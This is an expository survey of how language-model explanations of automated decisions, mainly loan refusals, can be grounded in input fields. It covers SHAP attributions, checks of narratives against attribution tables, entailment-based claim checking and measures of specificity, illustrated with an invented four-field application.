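# Grounding language-model explanations in input features: what it achieves and where it falls short

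## What it means to ground an explanation in the input

Grounding an explanation means tying each reason in it to an identifiable part of the input, the material a person or system used to make a decision. That part might be a field on an application form or a passage in a medical file. Grounding matters more now that large language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to a written prompt, increasingly write the explanations people receive when a bank, an agency or a piece of software turns them down. Such a model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, but the justification may mention facts that appear nowhere in the file or give reasons so broad that they would apply to anyone. Requiring each reason to refer to a specific part of the input makes both problems less likely.

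Credit is a common test case, partly because US law already requires something close to grounding. Lenders that refuse an application must state their principal reasons, a duty that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In 2022 it also issued guidance that the duty applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute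 and the official interpretation still stand.

### One refused loan

Take an invented loan application with four input fields, a field being one named item together with its value (many papers say "feature"). The loan term is 48 months, income is 2,400 a month, savings are unknown, and the applicant has been in the same job for six years. A model predicts a default risk of 0.50. The lender refuses any application whose predicted risk exceeds 0.40, and so refuses this one. The applicant might receive any of these letters:

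- Generic: "Your overall financial profile did not meet our lending criteria. We judged the risk of the loan to be too high."
- Fabricated: "You missed two payments last year, you have no savings, and you have held your job for only six months."
- Grounded: "You asked for a term of 48 months, which raised the predicted risk the most. Your income of 2,400 a month raised it too. The predicted risk came to 0.50, above our limit of 0.40."

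To mark the letters, one first breaks them into claims, the smallest parts of an explanation that can be true or false by themselves.

| Letter | Claim | What it can point to | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The profile did not meet the criteria | The refusal | Supported, but generic |
| Generic | The risk was too high | 0.50 against 0.40 | Supported, but generic |
| Fabricated | The applicant missed two payments | Nothing | Unsupported: goes beyond the record |
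| Fabricated | The applicant has no savings | Savings: unknown | Unsupported: goes beyond the record |
| Fabricated | The applicant has held the job for six months | Job: six years | Unsupported: contradicts the record |
| Grounded | The term is 48 months | Loan term | Supported |
| Grounded | The term raised the risk the most | No field; needs information about the model | Depends on what the writer had |
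| Grounded | Income is 2,400 a month | Income | Supported |
| Grounded | Income raised the risk | No field; needs information about the model | Depends on what the writer had |
| Grounded | The risk of 0.50 exceeds 0.40 | Prediction and threshold | Supported |

A claim is supported if the input is enough to justify it. The claim that the applicant missed two payments is unsupported, even if it is true, because the record doesn't mention them. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it adds something that can't be verified against the source. The savings claim is the easiest to accept by mistake, since "unknown" and "none" look alike on a quick reading. Real texts contain harder cases, and measuring support in them takes more care than glancing at a table.

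The generic letter contains nothing false, but the lender could send it to everyone it refuses, and this applicant can't learn from it what to correct. Official forms also allow such reasons. US mortgage lenders report their refusals with nine standard codes, the last of which is "Other". *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes that code as vague and hard to contest.

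The remaining two claims in the grounded letter are the ones whose mark depends on the writer. Anyone with the form can confirm that "the term is 48 months", but the four fields can't show whether "the term raised the risk", because that claim is about the model that made the prediction.

### Two settings

Papers on explanations by language models often run together two quite different arrangements.

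In one setup, the language model makes the decision and then explains it, producing a self-explanation. Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models the details of real mortgage applications and asked each to approve or deny, and to pick reason codes if it denied. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used loan records from the lending platform LendingClub. The prompt listed the borrower's fields and asked for a probability of repayment and a brief explanation in the same reply.

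In the other arrangement, a separate model makes the decision and the language model only reports it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict bad credit risk. A statistical tool then produced an attribution table, which gives each field a number for its contribution to one prediction. The language model received the applicant's field values, typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the threshold and the three largest contributions, and wrote an explanation of at most 250 words, called a narrative. In one narrative, it told an applicant that the risk was 70% against a threshold of 25%, and that the main cause was a requested term of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants.

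A reader can check a narrative against the table behind it, looking row by row for a wrong value or a reversed direction. This doesn't show whether the table itself describes the random forest well. A self-explanation comes with no table, but someone can compute one by running the language model many times on altered records. AlMarri and colleagues did this, using roughly 440 runs for a single loan with 21 fields. They checked the model's stated reasons against the resulting table, and the two often disagreed.

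In a poorer version of the second arrangement, the language model sees the application and the verdict but not how the verdict was reached. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) includes this version as a test condition. A loan officer creates the same setup by pasting the four fields and the word "refused" into a chatbot. Every statement in the reply about what raised the risk is then a guess, even if it quotes the form accurately.

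### SHAP values

The attribution tables in this literature mostly contain SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They start from a base value, the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the fields, and account for the distance between it and the actual prediction. For the refused loan:

| | Contribution | Running total |
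|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.30 |
| Loan term: 48 months | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Income: 2,400 a month | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Savings: unknown | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Job: six years | −0.02 | 0.50 |

To get these numbers, reveal the fields one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order can matter. Suppose that the 48-month term adds 0.16 when it comes before income but 0.24 when it comes after, because the model rates a long loan as riskier for someone on a low income. With four fields there are 24 possible orders, and income comes first in half of them, so the average for the term is 0.20. Income adds 0.06 before the term and 0.14 after it, which averages to 0.10. In general, for a set $F$ of $M$ fields,

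$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of field $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the fields in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the fields in which exactly the fields in $S$ come before field $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing up a prediction has three properties together. The contributions and the base value add up to the prediction; a missing field gets zero; and if a model changes so that a field's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its value does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, however, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that the choice of $v$ also has consequences. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "not knowing the income" means averaging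 over all applicants or substituting the income of a typical approved one. If the second choice gave a base value of 0.15, the four contributions would have to add up to 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the same applicant would get a different table from the same model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal letter should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the applicant wants to know where the application fell short.

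Averaging over orders also splits joint effects, which can leave a useful reason out of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each half of the pair, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries, even though correcting either half of the pair would have removed the full 4.

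In the table, unknown savings lower the risk by 0.08, although a reader might expect them to raise it. Van den Bulck and colleagues found similar effects in the German Credit dataset, which records loan applications from the 1970s. Unknown or absent savings, the lack of a checking account and a credit history labelled "critical" could all push the prediction towards approval. Language models often reversed the direction of these effects. gpt-4o-mini never described these values correctly, while gpt-4.1 and claude-sonnet-4-6 did so 80 to 94% of the time. A surprising direction may reflect a real pattern among borrowers or a flaw in the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports coding mistakes in German Credit, including a field for foreign workers with its two values swapped. The SHAP table can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it describes the model and not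 the borrowers. Either way, a letter that told our applicant "your savings are unknown, and this counted against you" would quote a real field correctly but misstate its effect on the decision.

### The argument for grounding

The case for grounding, which papers tend to assume more than state, comes to something like this:

1. A claim that names a field can be checked.
2. Requiring such claims reduces unsupported ones.
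3. The fields named are those the decision depended on.
4. Therefore a reader can use the explanation to judge the decision, predict similar ones, or contest it.

None of these steps holds by definition, and each needs its own test.

The first premise looks safest. It is close to trivial for plain values, but "the term is long" needs a standard of comparison that the form does not supply, and "the term raised the risk" needs the table. The second premise is an empirical claim about how language models behave under instructions, and even where it is true, its benefit is limited. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models wrote from personal sensor data, warns that an explanation kept within the evidence is not thereby correct or complete, "only more disciplined with respect to the evidence at hand".

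The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which doesn't follow from the first two. It requires an explanation to be complete, citing every field that influenced the decision, and sound, citing only those fields. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives a loan case in which both look doubtful. A language model received the same financial details twice, once in flawless English and once with frequent grammatical errors. The second version is a counterfactual input, a copy with something changed to test whether the decision changes too. The model approved the flawless version, citing low debt and a stable profession, and rejected the other, saying the credit score was "too low", although the score was the same in both. This is only one pair of replies, but it looks like post-rationalization, in which an answer comes first and a fitting reason follows. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited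 with Decision Explanation* (2026), a position paper, credits language models with producing plausible rationales but not with identifying where a decision came from.

Even all three premises together may not establish the conclusion. In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which bars admission. The explanation correctly identifies the assets and the relevant regulation but omits the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

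"Faithfulness" has two meanings in these papers, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both. In work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In the other sense, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the prediction. Research on narratives uses the first sense. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) states that it measures agreement with the SHAP table and the other data in the prompt, and that the result carries over to the prediction model only on the assumption that the table is correct. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses the second sense, and compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that really were. A reader who sees "98% faithful" in a paper that uses the first sense, and takes it in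 the second, has accepted the third premise without evidence.

From here on, an explanation is faithful if it reflects what the decision depended on. A narrative is accurate to the table if it gets the table's values, directions and order right.

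## When a claim is supported by a field, and when it is specific

The first premise, that a reader can check any claim that names a field, holds only for the parts of a claim that the record covers. A reader can check all of "your loan term is 48 months". The claim "your loan term raised the risk, because people tire of long commitments" names the same field but adds a theory about borrowers that appears neither on the form nor in the SHAP table, so the reader can check only part of it.

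### From copied values to guesses about character

| Kind of claim | Example for the refused loan | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied value | "Your loan term is 48 months" | The field |
| Comparison | "48 months is a long term" | The field and a standard, such as the average among approved applicants |
| Direction of influence | "The term raised the risk" | The sign of the term's entry in the attribution table |
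| Rank of influence | "The term mattered most" | The sizes of all the entries |
| Causal mechanism | "The term raised the risk because more can go wrong in four years" | Evidence about borrowers, or about how the model uses the term |
| Inference about the person | "You take on more than you can manage" | Evidence about this applicant that the four fields do not contain |

Whether a comparison is true can depend on which group the writer compares the applicant with. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their language models the averages for accepted applicants, while Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used averages over the whole training set. Suppose income averages 2,300 a month among all our lender's applicants and 3,100 among approved ones. Our applicant, on 2,400, is above the first average and below the second, so nobody can check "your income is below average" without knowing which average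 the writer meant.

The direction of an effect also has to be stated relative to a particular outcome. A field that raises the probability of default lowers the probability of repayment by the same amount, so "income had a positive effect" can mean two opposite things. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by instructing the model to describe every effect in relation to the same outcome. Fields are usually ranked by the absolute size of their effects, so our applicant's unknown savings, at −0.08, come third even though they helped the applicant. A list of reasons for the refusal would include only term and income.

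The table shows that the term added 0.20 but not why, so it can't support a claim about mechanism. The "because" in such a claim might refer to borrowers, who have more time to lose a job during a long loan, and a study of past repayments could support that. Or it might refer to the model, and then someone would have to examine how the model treats long loans. The figure of 0.20 is compatible with almost any explanation of either kind.

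Inferences about the person go furthest beyond the input fields. In one of the datasets that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a model predicts whether employees will leave, and a language model explains why someone was refused promotion. gpt-4o-mini told employees who did have outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and added that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It had replaced the real value with the most common one among accepted employees and drawn a conclusion about their character from it. In the student dataset, narratives told some students that their very poor health could affect their ability to focus. The health rating was correct, but the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used it.

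So the premise holds for the first four kinds of claim, provided that the checker has the right material, which may be the form, a standard of comparison or the table. For the last two, naming a field makes only part of the sentence checkable. There is some danger that a reader who confirms that part will accept the rest along with it. (The rubric in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* marks this sort of overreach item by item.)

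### Checking a narrative against its table

When a table exists, a program can do most of the checking. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model as an extractor. It receives the narrative and a list of all the field names with their descriptions, but not the table. For each field the narrative mentions, it returns the value, the direction of influence (+1 or −1), the rank and an "assumption", a sentence stating any reason the narrative gives for the effect. The first three can then be checked by a simple comparison with the table.

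A narrative for our refused loan might list the term, the savings and the income, in that order, as factors that raised the risk.

| Field | Extracted from the narrative | In the record and the table |
|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 48 months, raised the risk, 1st | 48 months, raised the risk, 1st |
| Savings | Unknown, raised the risk, 2nd | Unknown, lowered the risk, 3rd |
| Income | 2,400, raised the risk, 3rd | 2,400, raised the risk, 2nd |

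Values, directions and ranks each get their own accuracy score, all from the same formula:

$$A=\frac{\sum_{x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^{*})}{n-\#\{j:x_j=\varnothing\}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fields scored, $x_j$ is what the extractor found for field $j$, and $x_j^{*}$ is the correct entry. The function $\delta$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The symbol $\varnothing$ marks an item the narrative leaves unstated, and the formula drops it from both the numerator and the denominator. Our narrative leaves nothing unstated, so it scores 3/3 for values, 2/3 for directions and 1/3 for ranks.

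The rank score makes the mistake look worse than it is, because the narrative only swapped two neighbouring fields and any such swap makes two ranks wrong. Counting correctly ordered pairs would penalise it less, since two of the three pairs of fields are in the right order. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest such a measure, Kendall's tau, as an extension. The single wrong direction probably matters more to the applicant. Someone who reads that unknown savings counted against them may send in a bank statement, and with this model that could well raise the predicted risk.

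Dropping unstated items is reasonable, because narratives full of figures are unpleasant to read and a writer who describes an income as "modest" should not lose marks for it. But the choice affects the scores. Suppose another narrative wrongly gives the term as 36 months, calls the income modest and correctly reports the savings as unknown. It states two values and gets one right, so it scores 1/2. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use nearly the same check but count an unstated value as correct, which would give the same narrative 2/3. If a narrative states no values at all, the first formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, while the second gives a perfect score.

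Neither rule penalizes vagueness. Leaving out a field isn't penalized either, so a narrative that correctly describes the loan term and mentions no other field gets full marks on all three measures. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore report separately how many of the three most influential fields each narrative mentions. Anyone comparing accuracy figures between papers should check how each treats omitted fields before interpreting a difference of a few points.

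The extractor can make mistakes too. To test theirs, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the fields before generating 60 narratives, and the check flagged every one. This test was rather easy, because shuffling a table tends to produce several errors at once. Catching all 60 therefore shows little about how often the check would miss a single wrong direction. They also ran the check on 60 narratives written by members of their team, and it flagged eight. Seven of these contained real errors or wording too ambiguous to yield a rank or direction, leaving one false alarm among the 53 correct texts. Van den Bulck and colleagues later checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. To guard against models favouring text from their own family, they used an extractor from a company that had made none of the models writing the narratives.

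Ambiguous prose causes most of the trouble. He and Martens show a narrative that leaves the order of importance unclear, and five language models reading it did not all extract the same ranks. They resolve this by taking a majority vote among the five. The vote matters in their system because the check also triggers repairs, so a false alarm sends a correct narrative back for rewriting.

### Checking free text

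Many explanations are based on documents rather than tables or forms. The usual method is then to split the explanation into claims and test whether the document entails each one, meaning that anyone who accepts the document has to accept the claim. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true", where c is the claim.

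Splitting a sentence into separate claims keeps a correct part from being rejected with the rest. "You asked for a term of 48 months, which raised the predicted risk the most" contains a value, a direction and a rank. If the whole sentence is tested against the application form, it fails, even though its first part is correct. Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026), in *Rank, Don't Generate*, formally require each statement in an explanation of a product recommendation to express one opinion about one aspect of the product, because "the product is fun and easy to use" can't count as correct if the evidence supports only half of it.

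Entailment checkers are much less reliable than the extraction check. Si and colleagues compared models on twelve sets of human-labelled claims. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, ranging from 62.3 on one set of news summaries to 86.9 on another task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode averaged 84.4. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) report similar figures for strong models on eleven of these sets, where guessing would score about 50. If a checker marks 80% of single claims correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will mark all five claims in a short letter correctly only about a third of the time. These test sets are harder than a four-field form, so the scores are only loosely comparable with the 94 correct extractions out of 100. Still, checking is clearly easier when a table contains definite right answers.

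Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, were early in separating two questions that people tend to merge when they judge an explanation: whether the input grounds it, which they call factuality, and whether it leads to the prediction, which they call consistency. The fabricated letter to our applicant is consistent but not factual, since two missed payments and six months in a job would be decent reasons for a refusal if they were real. "You have held your job for six years, so we must refuse" is factual but not consistent, since six years in a job is no reason to refuse.

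Their cleanest test used small puzzles. A text lists who spends time with whom and what job each person has, then asks, for example, who hangs out with a student. A correct explanation consists of two sentences from the text, so exact matching is enough to check it. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with the answer but only 51.6% were factual. So at least 43% of its explanations supported the answer with something the text did not contain. Asking for the explanation first raised factuality to 72.8% but lowered consistency to 64.8%. A stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached 83.2% factuality and 96.4% consistency when it answered first. These models and rates are long out of date, but someone who judges a refusal letter by whether its reasons sound like reasons for refusing is still testing only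 consistency.

Ye and Durrett also used failed checks to improve accuracy. On the puzzles, answers with ungrounded explanations were usually wrong. When they discarded any answer whose explanation failed the check and moved on to the model's next candidate, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The gain would probably be smaller for loans, because no pair of fields on an application form implies a refusal in the way that the right two sentences in a puzzle imply the right answer.

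For messier texts they fell back on counting shared words, scoring each sentence of an explanation by the largest share of its words found in any one paragraph of the input. They call this a weak signal, and it is easy to see why. "The term is 36 months" shares four of its five words with "The term is 48 months". More sophisticated measures of resemblance have the same problem. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six systems that explain why a shopper would like a product. On BERTScore, which compares texts by the meanings of their words, the systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90. Kabongo and Guigue then split the explanations into statements and measured precision, the share of statements that a reference text supports, in two ways:

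$$P_{\text{whole}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(s'_k,e)\qquad\qquad P_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{l}\,f(s'_k,s_l)$$

The $s'_k$ are the $n$ statements in the generated explanation, $e$ is the whole reference text, the $s_l$ are the statements in it, and $f$ is a checker's score for support. The first version tests each generated statement against the whole reference, and the second tests it against the single reference statement that matches it best. Precision under the first version was between 4.4% and 32.9%.

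Those figures need some care because the reference is the review the shopper wrote about the product. An explanation that describes a jacket as warm gets no credit if the shopper wrote only about the zip, even if the jacket is warm. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to predict what a person would write, rather than from inventing facts. The gap between resemblance and support is still real, and it is a good reason to distrust any evaluation that reports only resemblance.

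### Where a simple mark is not enough

Missing information can lead to errors even in a form with four fields. The fabricated letter reported unknown savings as no savings. The reassuring claim "You have no missed payments" would also be unsupported, because the form has no field for missed payments. An automatic check can fail in at least two ways. If the extractor treats a value reported as unknown as if it were not reported, it will drop the item, and our narrative's score for values will change from 3/3 to 2/2. Some datasets also combine unknown and absent values, as German Credit does for savings, so a check that compares categories would pass both "you have no savings" and "we do not know your savings."

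A true statement can also come from outside the record. Bergeron and colleagues give the example of a document reporting that Apple's shares reached a record after strong international sales. The claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets contributed may be right, but they class it as hallucinated because the document doesn't mention the iPhone X or emerging markets. That strictness seems correct for a letter to a loan applicant, who can't tell facts the model remembered from ones it invented. Elsewhere it would rule out almost any sensible explanation. Ye and Durrett had this problem with a dataset in which people explain whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the question is whether she is the child's grandmother. The human explanation, that she may not be, rests on common knowledge about families, not the text,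 so they did not score factuality for that dataset. A reasonable compromise is to mark such claims separately and ask for a source for each. "Longer loans default more often" could then stay in the letter if the lender cited its repayment figures.

A claim that combines two fields can sometimes be split into one claim per field, as with "Your income is 2,400 and your savings are unknown." But "48 months is a long term for someone on 2,400 a month" can't be split, because it concerns the relation between the fields, so it has to be tested against the whole record. A checker that looks for the best single match, as in the second formula above, would mark it unsupported whatever standard of comparison the lender supplied, because no single field entails it.

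The claim "the long term counted for more because your income is low" is even harder to check. It is true of our invented model, and someone with the model could confirm it by trying the fields in different orders. But the SHAP table shows only the averaged contribution of 0.20, so someone with only the table would have to mark the claim unsupported.

In the remaining case, the explanation cites a correct value but invents a reason for its effect. In the employee data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. gpt-4o-mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The extraction check catches this error because the direction is wrong. It would miss an equally baseless reason if the direction were right, because it has nothing to compare the reason with.

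Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity as a substitute. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and they expected bad reasons to be improbable. "Exercise is unhealthy" has nearly three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they edited 47 extracted assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not consistently rise in the case that matters, when they reversed the directions in the SHAP tables so that the language models had to justify nonsense, such as goals lowering a football team's chance of an award. For two of the four models it fell. The models had either found plausible-sounding reasons or restored the expected directions without saying so. He and Martens also tried perplexity, found it uninformative and dropped it. I don't expect a better measure of plausibility to do much more, since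 these models are good at producing plausible reasons.

### Whether the text would fit another record

The generic letter passes every check described so far, but it isn't specific. A swap test shows this by checking whether the letter would still be correct if it were sent to another applicant. The other applicant should also have been refused, since otherwise the letter would be wrong simply because it says "refused". Suppose the lender refused 200 people this month. "The risk was above our limit" would be correct for all 199 others. "You asked for a term of 48 months" might be correct for 30 of them, and "you asked for 48 months on an income of 2,400" for one or two.

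This test is better for detecting empty letters than for ranking good ones. A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. For example, an applicant's reference number fits no other applicant but doesn't explain the refusal. Kabongo and colleagues exclude such details by requiring statements to be explanatory, which rules out "the product arrived while I was on vacation". A correct explanation can also score low if the reason is common. If 150 of the 200 refused applicants asked for 48 months and the model penalises long loans, a letter that names the loan term is correct even though it would fit most of the others.

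An experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues comes close to a measured swap test. They took 60 narratives written by people and 60 written by gpt-4o for the same records, 20 from each of three datasets. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the gpt-4o narrative closest to each human one. In 42 of 60 cases, it was the narrative for the same record. Picking at random within the right dataset would have matched about three, so most of the narratives were specific to their records. But the measure was barely sensitive to errors, and a narrative can be recognisably about one applicant while being wrong about why the lender refused them. When the researchers reversed the order and directions in the tables, average similarity to the human texts fell by only about 0.002 to 0.011, from roughly 0.92.

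Research on recommendations has simpler measures. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021) adopts them from earlier work. A "feature" here is an aspect of the product, such as a hotel's rooms.

| Measure | What it counts | How a bad set of loan letters could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Unique sentence ratio | Distinct explanations divided by all explanations | Add each applicant's name |
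| Feature matching ratio | Share of explanations that mention the expected feature | Mention income but give the wrong figure |
| Feature coverage ratio | Distinct features mentioned anywhere, divided by all features in the dataset | Mention fields at random |
| Feature diversity | Average number of features that two explanations share (lower is better) | Vary the reasons even where the real ones are the same |

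These measures do detect the crudest failures. On hotel reviews, an ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, wrote practically the same explanation for every guest and hotel. Its unique sentence ratio was 0.00, and pairs of its explanations shared ten features on average. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, did not reveal this repetition. The Transformer scored 15.88, while a system in which 17% of explanations were distinct scored 15.92.

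Supplying the feature as input made the largest difference. Li and colleagues' system mentioned the expected feature in 7 to 12% of explanations when given only the user and item identities, and in 77 to 89% when also given the feature. Variety by itself was of little use, since another system produced 94 to 96% distinct explanations but mentioned the expected feature in no more than 10% of them.

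Kabongo and Guigue object that feature measures of this kind rely on exact matching and ignore whether the text is favourable or unfavourable. This is a serious gap for a loan letter, because "your unknown savings counted against you" and "your unknown savings counted in your favour" mention the same field. Their statement-level precision addresses the problem by testing whole claims. The later benchmark by Kabongo and colleagues has systems choose from statements extracted from real reviews instead of generating them. In one version, systems can choose from the statements about all products, which can lead to explanations that would suit any of them, while in the other they can choose only from statements about the product in question.

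The second version guarantees that an explanation is specific to the product, but it doesn't make it specific to the shopper. On that measure, a simple baseline based on how often statements occurred in a user's history matched or beat a purpose-built model. For toys, the baseline scored 0.08 higher on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. A lender's letter could similarly be specific to four-year loans but generic among the people who asked for one.

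Support and specificity are therefore separate properties, and a claim about our applicant can have either without the other:

| | Specific | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "You asked for 48 months on an income of 2,400 a month" | "The risk of the loan was too high" |
| Unsupported | "You have held your job for only six months" | "You have had difficulty managing money" |

The specific but false claim is the easiest faulty claim to deal with, because the applicant knows how long they have held their job and can object. The claim in the last cell is harder to dispute because it would fit nearly anyone whom a lender turns down, many of them would partly recognise themselves in it, and no field on the form contradicts it. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a similar claim in the narratives for students who had never failed a class, some of whom read that "your record shows you've faced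 challenges in the past".

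## Ways of tying each claim to a field

These checks apply to a letter that already exists, but a lender would rather produce letters that pass them. It can intervene when writing the prompt, setting the output format, or choosing what material the language model sees, or after the model has written a draft. Some techniques make a particular error impossible, while others only make it rarer.

### Instructions to stay within the record

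The easiest technique is to add a few lines to the prompt. For our applicant, they might read: "Use only the four fields below. Where the form gives no value, write 'not stated'. If nothing here shows how a field affected the decision, say so." The model receives these lines with the fields and the verdict, and writes the letter in one pass.

Letting the model leave a gap is probably the more useful half, since a model told to fill every line will write something on each one. He and Martens allow this even in the prompt for their extraction check, which tells the model to return "None" where a narrative gives no reason for an effect.

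Instructions make some errors less common but cannot rule any out, because the model can still write anything. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt, which contained the SHAP table and a request for a narrative, with a longer one that also told the model to convey the order and direction of the effects. Across four language models, the longer prompt raised the share of correct directions from 77–92% to 96–99% and the share of correct ranks from 64–80% to 82–93%. The share of values copied correctly hardly changed, at 94–99% with either prompt.

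However, no instruction can supply missing information. Suppose two lenders refuse our application, one because its model penalises long loans and the other because its model penalises low incomes. A chatbot that sees only the four fields and the word "refused" gets the same prompt in both cases, so it can give both applicants the right reason only by luck. *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument more generally. It calls asking a language model for an explanation based on the input and the prediction alone "theoretically wrong", because a different predictive model could reach the same predictions by different logic. A chatbot that followed our instructions exactly would correctly reply that it can't tell what raised the risk, but the lender would still have to state its reasons.

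### Fixed names, and slots that code fills

The next technique limits the language model's choice of words. In a mild version, the prompt lists the permitted field names and a program rejects any reply that uses another. In a stricter version, the letter is a template: "You asked for a term of [loan term]. This [raised/lowered] the predicted risk." Code fills the blanks, copying "48 months" from the form and choosing "raised" because the loan term's entry in the attribution table is positive.

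A template like this can't misquote a value or reverse a direction. It couldn't have included the missed payments in the fabricated letter, because it has no slot for them. Fixed names also make it easier to compare a model's reasons across repeated runs.

The words around a correctly filled slot can still mislead. For our applicant, the template "You have held your job for only [job]" would produce "only six years", which presents six years as a short time. Missing values need their own sentences, or the code will produce "You have savings of unknown". Filling the slots correctly also doesn't ensure that the right fields were selected. A letter could report the job and the savings correctly but leave out the loan term.

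Templates are also dull to read. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish narratives from older "descriptions", which put attribution scores or pairs of fields and values into sentences without connecting them. Most recent systems let a language model write the prose and use slots at an earlier step. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* to explain an image classifier's mistakes. A program blurred one part of the picture at a time until the classification changed, and code then inserted the name of that part into a fixed sentence in the prompt.

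In one photograph, the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed its answer. When its prompt included the fixed sentence about the cloud, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without that sentence, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's elongated shape, a sensible guess but not what the blurring test had found. The narratives in the study always mentioned the part of the picture that the prompt supplied. But GPT-4 added the resemblance to a trail itself, and the blurring test provides no evidence for it.

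### Narratives from an attribution table

For tables and forms, Martens and colleagues proposed SHAPstories, and most later work on narratives uses some version of their pipeline. Given a trained prediction model and one applicant's record, a program computes the prediction and the SHAP values. It then assembles a prompt that describes the dataset and its fields, explains how to read SHAP values, gives the predicted class and ends with the table. The prompt's instructions are to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covers only the fields with the largest absolute SHAP values and closes with a summary.

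Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cut the table to the top four fields and give each row five entries. For our applicant, the income row would hold the field's name, its SHAP value (+0.10), the applicant's value (2,400), an average (2,300) and a short description such as "monthly income". The description matters most when field names are cryptic. In the student data, for example, "goout" stands for how often a student goes out with friends.

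With this prompt, the language model no longer has to guess which fields mattered, but it can still copy the table incorrectly. In the loan example that Martens and colleagues published, the record lists the applicant as a renter, but the model wrote that they "reside in their own house". It also called savings of under 100 Deutsche Marks "significant". The researchers printed the first reply they obtained rather than picking a good one. The model can also invent mechanisms, which is unsurprising when the prompt asks for a plausible story. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected to unproven assumptions, and one complaint was that the narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

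A narrative that copies its table perfectly also copies any error in it. Suppose a programmer passes on the SHAP values for "will repay" instead of those for "will default". Every sign in our applicant's table is then reversed, and a narrative faithful to the table will report that the 48-month term lowered the risk. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested something similar by reversing the signs and the order in their tables. Depending on the model, only 15 to 31% of the directions in the narratives matched the original table, so the narratives repeated most of the planted errors.

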